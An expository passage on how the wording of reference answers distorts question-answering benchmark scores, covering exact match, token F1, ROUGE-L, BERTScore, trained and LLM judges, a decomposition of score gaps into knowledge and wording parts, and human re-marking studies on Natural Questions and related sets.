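# Matching the Reference Answer's Wording as a Confound in Question-Answering Evaluation

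## How a benchmark scores an answer against a reference

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with one or more answers that its makers accept as correct, called reference answers or gold answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A program or a second model scores each of a model's answers by comparing it with the reference answer, and the average becomes the model's score. The practice developed around short factual questions, where the answer is usually a name or a date, and it now extends to explanations and medical advice that take a paragraph or more.

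Comparing an output with a reference takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. But most scoring programs measure how closely two texts resemble each other, which is only an indirect measure of whether the answer is right. Resemblance and correctness usually go together, but a model can score well by picking up the phrasing of the references without the facts, or score poorly by stating the right fact in different words. How well resemblance tracks correctness depends on where the references come from and how the program compares the texts.

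### Where reference answers come from

Every benchmark takes its reference answers from a particular source, and the answers keep that source's typical length, format, vocabulary and register. These features are the benchmark's reference wording.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, takes its answers from Wikipedia. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed paid crowdworkers a paragraph, asked them to write up to five questions about it, and had them highlight the smallest segment that answered each one. A SQuAD reference is therefore a fragment of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "gravity" or "within a cloud". People can reasonably disagree about where the fragment should begin and end. When the researchers scored one worker's answers against other workers' answers to the same questions, only 77.0% matched exactly on the test set. Most of the mismatches came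 from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) is built from queries that people typed into Google without a passage in front of them. Annotators saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. They marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and where possible a short one (an entity, a set of entities, or yes or no). Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made a popular version called NQ-Open by keeping only the questions with short answers and discarding any answer of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because longer ones "often resemble extractive snippets rather than canonical answers". The filter is reasonable, but it means that a correct answer in a full sentence will almost never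 exactly match an NQ-Open reference.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) is at the other extreme. It collected 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and used the highest-voted reply to each as the reference. These replies average about 130 words, compared with 3.2 for the second version of SQuAD and 2.0 for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) labelled the sentences of long answers from ELI5 and two other sources by function. In each source, about half the sentences did something other than answer the question directly, such as giving an example or background. The top reply is also often not the only good one, since 63% of the ELI5 threads had at least one other reply that passed the same voting threshold.

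MedQuAD, a medical collection, has the most distinctive register of the four. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering*, built its 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 health websites, mostly run by US government agencies. They used hand-made patterns, rather than patients' own questions, to turn the section titles of each web page into questions, and took the text under each title as the answer. The reference for "Who is at risk for Langerhans Cell Histiocytosis?" explains what a risk factor is and advises the reader to talk to a doctor before it names any risks. One sample answer, on acromegaly, is a single 15-word sentence, while *MedLM* (2024) reports answers of more than 4,000 words, with the most relevant information usually near the start. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) used MedQuAD as a stand-in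 for the rather different health questions that people post on Reddit, partly because forum posts come without validated answers.

The scoring method also shapes the references. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easier evaluation as an advantage of highlighted spans over free-form answers. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, argued that scores based on word overlap limit how complex a dataset can be. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, argued that such scores also affect the models, because they push developers towards systems that imitate the "threadbare, minimal ground-truth answers that crowd workers tend to write". Huang inferred this from how the scores work and did not measure it, but the incentive is easy to see from the formulas.

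### The scoring methods

Srivastava and Memon (2024) surveyed 52 datasets in *Towards Robust Evaluation* and found that benchmarks usually score short answers with exact match and F1, and use ROUGE and similar measures for answers that are longer or in the annotator's own words. Neural scores and language-model judges came later.

**Exact match** gives 1 if the answer equals a reference after light clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The official SQuAD script, which Hugging Face hosts, lowercases both texts, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. If a question has several references, the script keeps the best score. Small differences can still prevent a match. For example, "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which does not equal "napoleon".

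**Token F1** gives partial credit for shared words. After the same clean-up, let *c* be the number of words that answer and reference have in common (counting repeats), *a* the number of words in the answer, and *r* the number in the reference. Precision is *c/a*, recall is *c/r*, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*a* + *r*)

F1 weights every word equally and ignores word order, so an answer that scrambles the reference's words scores 1. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected examples from SQuAD that F1 scores poorly. For a question about what people believe about two classes of computational problem, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP" is a different claim and is wrong here, but its F1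 is 0.84. For a question about sea levels, the equivalent answer "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the reference "50–140 cm".

**ROUGE-L** takes word order into account. Lin designed it in *ROUGE* for summaries, replacing the count of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. With precision and recall weighted equally, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against the reference "police killed the gunman", and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. The organizers of the summarization contests of the time counted only recall, which extra words can never lower. Long answers overlap somewhat with the reference even when they were written for a different question. On ELI5, Fan and colleagues' baseline, which returned the stored answer to the most similar training question, got a ROUGE-L of 12.5 out of 100, while their best models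 got 23.1.

**BERTScore** measures how similar two words are instead of checking whether they are identical. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, ran both texts through a neural language model, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the answer, and the average similarity is recall. Matching in the other direction gives precision, and F1 combines the two. "Consumers prefer imported cars" can therefore get credit against "people like foreign cars". Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the paper offers a rescaling that makes them easier to read without changing rankings. Getting a verdict of correct or incorrect requires picking a threshold, as *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) did. Because the score is an average over tokens, one wrong date in a long sentence barely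 changes it, unless the user turns on an optional weighting for rare words.

**Trained answer-equivalence models** learn from human judgments how to compare a candidate answer with the reference. Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether a candidate could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. They collected more than 23,000 ratings and used about 9,000 of them to train a classifier called BEM to predict the raters' judgments. The candidate has to be able to replace the reference, but not the reverse, so a candidate that improves on the reference gets full credit, as "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" did where the reference was just "HIV/AIDS".

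**LLM judges** are general language models given instructions for marking answers. In the standard setup, described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. An early prompt in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) listed those three items and asked whether the candidate was correct. Current prompts are more detailed. The one in *RECON* (2026) allows paraphrase and extra correct detail but fails any answer that omits or contradicts a key fact, and the one in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tells the judge to ignore style, length and tone. Whether a given judge follows such an instruction has to be tested. A judge can also work without a reference, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*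 (2026) notes that such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on the reference inherit its gaps.

### The treaty example

Suppose the question is "When was the treaty signed?" and the stored reference is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951". One model copies the reference except for the year, which it gets wrong. Another gives only the correct year. The table shows scores for both answers and three variations. The ROUGE-L scores use all eight words of the reference and weight precision and recall equally.

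| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951 | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957 | no | 0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| It was signed in 1951 | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1951 | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1957 | no | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without its article, the reference has seven words. The wrong sentence also has seven and shares six of them, so its F1 is 12/14, or 0.86. The bare "1951" is one word, which is also in the reference, so its F1 is 2/8, or 0.25.

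The wrong sentence gets credit for the wording it shares with the reference, while the bare year loses credit because the other six words are missing, even though its fact is right. When a grader has to give a yes-or-no verdict, the first effect leads to lenient errors, which mark wrong answers correct, and the second leads to strict errors, which mark correct answers wrong. No cut-off on F1 gets both treaty answers right. A cut-off of 0.25 or below accepts both, one above 0.86 rejects both, and anything in between accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

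Exact match, F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare the answer with the reference without using the question, so they cannot identify "1951" rather than "signed" as the word that answers it. BEM and LLM judges also receive the question, which makes it possible for them to give the year more weight than the other words.

A fix for correct answers that score too low can leave wrong answers scoring too high. If the benchmark's makers add "1951" as a second reference, the bare year gets a full score, but the wrong sentence stays at 0.86. The script keeps the best result over all the references, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) likewise corrects only scores that are too low. For search questions, it runs exact match first and calls an LLM judge only on a miss, to recover correct answers in different words. That is sensible because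 exact match gives no credit for good phrasing when the year is wrong, and nearly all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers that are worded differently.

### When reference wording becomes a confound

A confound is something other than the quantity of interest that affects the score and differs between the systems compared. If two models both answer every date question with a bare year, for example, their F1 scores greatly understate what they know. The wording does not confound the comparison, however, because it lowers both scores alike and the model that knows more dates still scores higher.

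On a hundred questions like the treaty one, a model that copies the references' sentence pattern but gets every year wrong averages 0.86, while a model that gives every year correctly as a bare number averages 0.25. These averages rank the two models in the reverse order of their knowledge of dates. Real differences are less extreme, but they arise easily. SQuAD and ELI5 both come with large training sets, so a developer can train a model on thousands of answers from the same source as the test references. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT both with no examples and with 64 question-answer pairs from NQ-Open's training set in its prompt. A general-purpose assistant that has had neither this training nor examples in its prompt may answer in a friendly paragraph. Training examples can teach facts as well as phrasing, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself show which of the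 two improved.

Whether any of this counts as a confound also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If a downstream program needs a short span to paste into a database field, a model that returns a paragraph has failed part of the task. But the same gap in scores is misleading when someone cites it as evidence that one model knows more medicine or law than another.

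## How wording and knowledge combine in one score

### The score formula

A system's average score depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the share of its answers that are correct. The match rate, *c*, is the share of those correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-match rate, *f*, is the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers contribute *qc* to the average and wrong answers contribute (1 − *q*)*f*, so the expected score is

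S = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*

The formula also covers graders that give partial credit, such as token F1, if *c* is the average score of correct answers and *f* is the average score of wrong answers. The strict error is then 1 − *c* and the lenient error is *f*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that a raw score is too high when the system's accuracy *q* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *c*) and too low when *q* is above it. The two errors cancel when *q* equals that value, which is 75% for a judge with *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3.

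Real graders differ a lot on both rates. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured these rates against human labels on answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Grader | *c* | *f* | Accuracy at which the score is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 9% |
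| BEM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 72% |
| LLM judge (yes or no) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 12% |

Exact match therefore understates the accuracy of almost every system, while BEM overstates it for any system that is right less than 72% of the time. These rates depend on the answers being graded as much as on the grader. In the same paper's pilot study, which used answers from two other models, exact match accepted 67 of 115 correct answers (58%) and none of the 26 wrong ones.

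### Splitting the gap between two systems

Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer, so *f* = 0. System A is right on 60% of the questions and has a match rate of 0.90, so it scores 54. System B is right on 75%, but it phrases its answers less like the references and has a match rate of 0.60, so it scores 45. The ranking is wrong even though every answer the grader accepted was correct. B would need a match rate above 0.72 to outscore A.

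With *f* = 0, the gap in scores splits into two parts:

S_A − S_B = (*q*_A − *q*_B) × (*c*_A + *c*_B)/2 + (*c*_A − *c*_B) × (*q*_A + *q*_B)/2

The first term, the knowledge part, is the difference in accuracy multiplied by the average match rate. The second, the wording part, is the difference in match rate multiplied by the average accuracy. The two terms add up to *q*_A*c*_A − *q*_B*c*_B because the cross terms cancel when you multiply out the brackets. Here the knowledge part is −0.15 × 0.75, or −11.25 points, and the wording part is 0.30 × 0.675, or +20.25 points, for a total of 9 points, A's lead.

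The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to explain differences between two populations' rates, such as death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, showed that it is a special case of a regression method that economists developed independently in the 1970s. They also pointed out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates, not the individual records. Anyone who knows *q* and *c* for two systems can therefore split the gap without seeing the answers.

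Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, applied this method to mean earnings, which are also a product of two factors, the mean earnings of those who earned anything and the share of people who did. In 1980, mean earnings in the United States differed by $5,857 between Black and White men. The difference in earners' mean earnings accounted for 74.6% of this gap, and the difference in the share who earned anything accounted for the rest.

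The formula averages the effects from two possible orders of changing B's accuracy and match rate to A's. Changing accuracy first lowers the score by 9 points, and changing the match rate then raises it by 18. In the other order, the match rate raises the score by 22.5 points and accuracy then lowers it by 13.5. The net gain is 9 points either way. Each effect differs between the orders by the product of the differences in accuracy and match rate, here 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 points, so the order matters little when the systems are close in either one. One can instead report that product as a separate interaction term, but Das Gupta preferred averaging because it leaves only two effects to interpret.

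Das Gupta also warned that such effects are not necessarily causes. The "wording part" includes anything that makes the grader accept one system's correct answers more readily than another's. If A's correct answers are mostly dates and B's are mostly explanations, their match rates will differ even if both systems write in the same style.

### When wrong answers earn credit

Once *f* is above 0, the gap has a third part. Writing *q̄*, *c̄* and *f̄* for the averages over the two systems,

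S_A − S_B = (*q*_A − *q*_B)(*c̄* − *f̄*) + (*c*_A − *c*_B)*q̄* + (*f*_A − *f*_B)(1 − *q̄*)

The last term is the extra credit that one system's wrong answers get. It is close to zero with exact match. It can be large with graded overlap on long answers, because references from one source share stock phrases unrelated to the particular question.

Suppose each medical reference answer is 100 words long, and 40 of those words are stock phrasing such as advice to see a doctor. System D also writes 100 words and reproduces those 40, so its token F1 is 80/200, or 0.40, even if every fact is wrong. Getting the facts right adds 20 shared words and raises the score to 0.60. System E writes 100 words in its own style. It shares 10 words with the reference when it is wrong and 30 when it is right, so it scores 0.10 and 0.30 respectively.

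If D answers half the questions correctly and E answers 80% correctly, D averages 0.50 and E averages 0.26. The difference in knowledge contributes −6 points to D's 24-point lead, the extra credit for D's correct answers contributes +19.5, and the extra credit for its wrong answers contributes +10.5. More knowledge could not close the gap, because E would average only 0.30 if it answered every question correctly, while D would average 0.40 even if it answered every question wrong.

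Although the numbers here are invented, there is also a floor in real results. The ELI5 baseline that returned a stored answer to a different question got more than half the ROUGE-L of the best models. The height of the floor depends on the grader. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested whether a memorised, formulaic phrase would raise the marks that an LLM-based system gave to exam responses, and found only a very small effect. The test covered one phrase and one scoring system, so it is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, but it shows that a grader need not reward stock phrasing the way word overlap does.

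### What a score leaves undetermined

One score can't determine the formula's three unknowns. If *f* = 0, A's score of 54 also fits a system that is right on 54% of questions and always matches the reference wording when right, or one that is right on 90% and matches the wording in 60% of those answers. In this case, the score only sets a lower limit on accuracy. If *f* can be above 0, it doesn't even do that: with *c* and *f* both at 0.54, every accuracy from 0 to 100% gives a score of 54. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only makes the measurement of S more precise.

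*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0 on 200 tasks before further training. For 167 of the tasks, the scoring program looked for a final line beginning with "ANSWER:", which the model did not reliably write. Spot-checks found responses that reasoned correctly and reached the right answer. When the match rate is near 0, *q* cannot be inferred from the score, so any gain after training could come from learning to write the line, from reasoning better in a structured format, or from the skill that the training was meant to teach. Separating these explanations requires scoring the untrained model with a method that accepts other formats.

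The same gap in information can hide failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The standard correction for a grader's errors put the defect rate at zero or less. According to the paper, a reader who sees only the judge's 0% cannot put any limit on the true defect rate.

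Having people mark a sample of each system's answers for correctness would settle the matter. The sample gives estimates of all three quantities, and rearranging the formula to *q* = (S − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) then corrects the score on the full benchmark. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that this correction assumes *c* is greater than *f*. If the two are equal, the score carries no information about accuracy.

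Scoring the same outputs a second time with a more tolerant program gives less information but takes much less work. Accuracy cannot have changed, so any change in the score comes from *c* and *f*. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics-olympiad problems, rescored leading models' outputs this way. Its official scoring compares answers by position, so one missing line can spoil a whole row. Light repairs to the format raised GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1, but did not change the scores of runs that were already clean.

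### Shared and unequal grading errors

If a grader's *c* and *f* are the same for both systems, the wording terms vanish and the gap becomes (*c* − *f*)(*q*_A − *q*_B). With *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6. A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, but the order stays the same as long as *c* is greater than *f*, so a very strict grader can still rank systems correctly. Kamalloo and colleagues found roughly this on CuratedTREC, an older question set whose references are text patterns instead of fixed strings. Pattern matching was too strict, but it mostly kept the order that human markers gave.

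When a judge's error rates differ between two models, its scores can reverse their order, as with A and B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, and well over half of the wrong responses from both. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen instead of 4.8 ahead. A second judge also ranked Qwen higher. On mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, both judges gave Qwen a lead of about 4 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

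Fiedler's judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of unequal match rates, not about whether reference wording causes them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the cause. It compared 36 models under scoring by text patterns and found that failures depended on model family, size and task. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B by 18 places in the ranking and raised the much smaller Gemma-3 4B by 6. Some models followed the format instructions but lost credit because they put too many words where the answer belonged.

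Attempts at leniency can also introduce unequal errors. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a leaderboard where models were asked to put their final answer in a box. If a model didn't, the grader searched the rest of the text for an option letter. The less often a model used the box, the more of its answers were scored leniently, so the grader's error depended on the model's formatting habits.

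### Construct-irrelevant variance

Educational testing calls this problem "construct-irrelevant variance". A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of medicine. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) used the term for reliable differences in scores that come from something else. These differences are reliable in the sense that they recur each time the test is given, so they do not average out like noise.

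Messick distinguished two forms, irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a science test requires so much reading that poor readers cannot show what they know. A low match rate similarly lowers the score of a model that phrases correct answers differently from the references. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, and one of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test in which some musicians have already practised the piece. A model trained on thousands of answers from the benchmark's own source has a similar advantage, because familiarity with the phrasing can raise *c* and, under overlap scoring, *f*.

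The conditions for the problem are common in language-model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of them, and the only method in 40.7%. Structured output such as JSON was required for at least some tasks in 21.1%, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The review counted practices, so it doesn't show how many of those scores are distorted. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of format requirements, checking any program that extracts answers, and testing formatting skill separately.

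Other recent work looks for the problem in the pattern of scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires that benchmarks for the same ability agree with each other (convergent validity) and that their agreement distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both requirements to 56 benchmarks. The second is the important one for reference wording. Two medical benchmarks with references from the same kind of website could agree closely because both reward the same phrasing, and their agreement would look like evidence that both measure medical knowledge.

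### Answer format as a skill

Some researchers count format failures against the model on purpose. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested how long models can keep up a simple calculation, treated them as "a limitation of the model". Some Qwen3 models, for example, wrote the whole sum inside the tags meant for the answer. The paper gave models clear instructions with examples and reported the rate of format failures separately.

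Messick's framework allows format to count in this way. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant if the construct is a broader "mathematical power" that includes communication. A test's reading demands are also legitimate if the test is only meant to predict performance in a job that requires reading. So the argument holds when the intended use needs the format and the question states it, but is much weaker for reference wording that nobody asked for. For example, a model that answers a medical question correctly but leaves out the website's usual advice to see a doctor has not failed to follow an instruction.

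The argument also justifies only part of the formula. A correct answer in an unusable format may be worth nothing to the user, which can justify a low *c*. But the argument doesn't support a high *f*, because the right format makes a wrong answer no more useful and may make the error more likely to go unnoticed.

Even where format matters, a single score is a poor way to measure it. With *f* = 0 the score is *q* times *c*, so a system can make up for a 10% fall in accuracy with an equivalent rise in its match rate, and few users would accept that trade. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests format-following separately, with 5,000 test cases. It compares each model's formatted response with its response to the same question without format requirements. This distinguishes a model that can change its format from one whose default format already fits, and the two measures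 ranked models differently.

An ordinary benchmark can also report accuracy and format separately. *OpenTWBench* found that one model scored 20.8% on civics questions when a program searched its free-form output for an option letter, and 93.9% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. The prompts differed as well as the scoring, so the gap is not due only to how the program read the output. But the program did misread output at one point, when it picked out the letter "W", which was not an option. The leaderboard now shows the strict and lenient scores side by side so that readers can see how much of a low score comes from format.

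## What human re-marking of benchmark answers shows

Several research groups have had people re-mark answers that a program had already scored. One can work out all three quantities in the score formula from the human verdicts.

### Twelve systems on Natural Questions

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten were specialised question-answering systems that look up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were InstructGPT, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answered without looking anything up, prompted once with no examples and once with 64. Two of the authors judged all 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. They could use a search engine but did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was the reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled those.

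Human marks were higher than exact-match scores for every system, by 24 points on average, but the gap varied widely. The last column below is the exact-match score divided by the human score.

| System | Exact match | Right according to people | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 0.78 |
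| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 0.74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 0.73 |

This division assumes that exact match never accepts a wrong answer, which the study's design guarantees. The researchers kept the original references, added every answer that people had accepted, and then rescored the systems. Any answer that matched an original reference therefore still counted as right, even if the reference was one of the occasional mistaken ones, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

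Human re-marking found InstructGPT without examples and R2-D2 equally accurate, but their exact-match scores differed by 40.2 points. The decomposition therefore attributes the whole gap to wording. DPR was the least accurate of the 12 systems, yet its exact-match score was 33.3 points higher than that of InstructGPT without examples. The knowledge part of that difference is −6.0 points and the wording part is +39.3.

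The two versions of InstructGPT give the cleanest comparison because the underlying model is the same. Adding 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points and its judged accuracy by 4.4. In the decomposition, 1.4 points of the exact-match gain come from knowledge and 19.9 from wording (19.3 or 20.5, depending on which factor is changed first). The 4.4-point rise in accuracy amounts to 13 questions out of 301, so chance could explain much of it, but chance could not plausibly explain the gain attributed to wording. The examples paired questions with short reference answers, so they most likely helped mainly by showing the model how briefly to answer.

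Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions with several valid answers, often with one missing from the references. In 15.0%, the level of detail differed, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960", and about 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. So part of what the formula counts as wording comes from incomplete references. But both versions of InstructGPT were scored against the same references, so gaps in them cannot easily explain why the model's match rate more than doubled.

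The study also used Kendall's τ to compare how the scoring methods ranked the systems. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems, 0 if they agree no more than by chance, and −1 if they are opposites.

| Scoring method | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 |
| BEM | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.79 |

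In the published scores, exact match put 39 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order as people did and 24 in the opposite order, with ties in the other three. Seventeen of the 24 reversals involve one of the two InstructGPT versions. Without those versions, τ rises to about 0.66. Exact match was thus a reasonable way to rank the specialised systems, whose match rates were similar, but it failed when a model with a different style of answering was included.

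The judges and BEM recovered correct answers in unfamiliar wording, but they also gave more credit to wrong answers that were long and detailed. People rated InstructGPT more accurate with examples than without (75.8% against 71.4%), while the InstructGPT judge reversed the order (67.8% against 77.1%), as did BEM. GPT-4 scored the two versions equally. Without examples, the model tended to write long statements with extra information, and 47 of its 86 wrong answers contained claims that the researchers could not trace to a source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of those 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

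### Verbose answers and looser matching

One simple response to long answers is to look for the reference anywhere inside them. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* did this for four chatbots and language models while keeping exact match for DPR + FiD, a specialised system trained to give short answers. People marked the answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The Natural Questions results were:

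| System | Right according to people | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 57.9% |
| DPR + FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% |

Human marking reverses the program's ranking of DPR + FiD above ChatGPT-3.5. The gap between their program-marked scores has three parts, which can be calculated from the precision and recall the paper reports for each marking program. ChatGPT-3.5 gains about 3 points from its greater accuracy. DPR + FiD gains about 6.5 points because the program accepted 85% of its correct answers and only 76% of ChatGPT-3.5's. ChatGPT-3.5 regains about 2 points from wrong answers that the program accepted because they contained the reference answer. The paper's example of this error is a question about who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. An answer that names F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend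 of Ernest Hemingway would pass because it contains the right name.

The paper's claim that the two rankings diverge significantly is too strong for these figures. The swap is the only difference on Natural Questions, and on TriviaQA the program and the people ranked all five systems in the same order. The program's match rate on TriviaQA was about 0.90 for every system, so differences in wording could do little to distort its ranking. A later table in the paper lists other human scores, but they do not fit its own precision and recall figures. One person marked DPR + FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, while two others marked ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat. Differences between markers could therefore explain some of the differences between systems, but not the swap, because the same person marked both systems involved.

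A GPT-3.5 judge did worse than the program on the longest answers. It ranked Bing Chat last on Natural Questions, although people had ranked it first. The judge accepted 94% of DPR + FiD's correct answers, which averaged about 5 tokens, but only 65% of Bing Chat's, which averaged about 50. Across all systems, its verdicts were right 90% of the time for answers of up to 35 tokens and 40% for those above 175. When Kamalloo and colleagues used the same model as a judge, it was too lenient towards long answers. The prompts and answers were different, so the direction of a judge's length bias may not carry over from one setup to another. Both results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how current judges behave.

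*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) examined models that wrote long answers from passages they were given. Graduate students marked 1,200 answers from four models on three benchmarks, and found 961 right and 239 wrong. Exact match accepted 22% of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Among the correct answers with low F1, 61% said more than the reference did. For example, one answer named a composer and a city as well as the theatre the question asked for.

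The paper recommended scoring long answers by token recall alone, since extra words cannot lower it. Recall averaged 0.85 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. It tracked the human marks better than F1, BERTScore or BEM, but not as well as a GPT-4 judge. The researchers then used recall to rescore the models on the full benchmarks, along with FiD, which had been trained separately on each benchmark.

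| Model | Natural Questions, exact match | Natural Questions, recall | TopiOCQA, exact match | TopiOCQA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 54.5 | 36.5 | 61.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 18.3 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 58.0 | 2.7 | 67.4 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 59.3 | 1.0 | 61.4 |

GPT-3.5 trails FiD by 45 points on exact match but leads it by 3.5 on recall. Flan-T5's training data included Natural Questions but not TopiOCQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. Its exact-match score is close to FiD's on Natural Questions and half of FiD's on TopiOCQA, while its recall is much closer to FiD's on both. One would expect this if training on a benchmark teaches its answer format, although the training could also have taught some of the facts. Recall is also a lenient measure. A model can raise it by listing several candidate answers, and wrong answers scored 0.23 on average under recall,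 compared with 0.10 under F1. GPT-3.5's lead over FiD in recall is therefore weaker evidence than a human re-marking of both systems would be.

### Overlap scores as labels for other research

These errors also affect research on other subjects. Researchers who build hallucination detectors, which try to flag a model's false statements, need to know which answers in their test data are false. Many of them label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below a cut-off.

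Using a ROUGE-L cut-off to label hallucinations is risky for long answers. Suppose the reference has two words, which is typical of Natural Questions, and the cut-off is 0.3. An answer of *n* words can score at most 4/(*n* + 2), even if it contains both words in order. The maximum is 0.31 for 11 words and 0.29 for 12, so every answer of 12 words or more counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

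In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much the labelling method affects the scores of six detectors of wrong answers. They generated answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They then evaluated each detector twice, first with labels from ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and then with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

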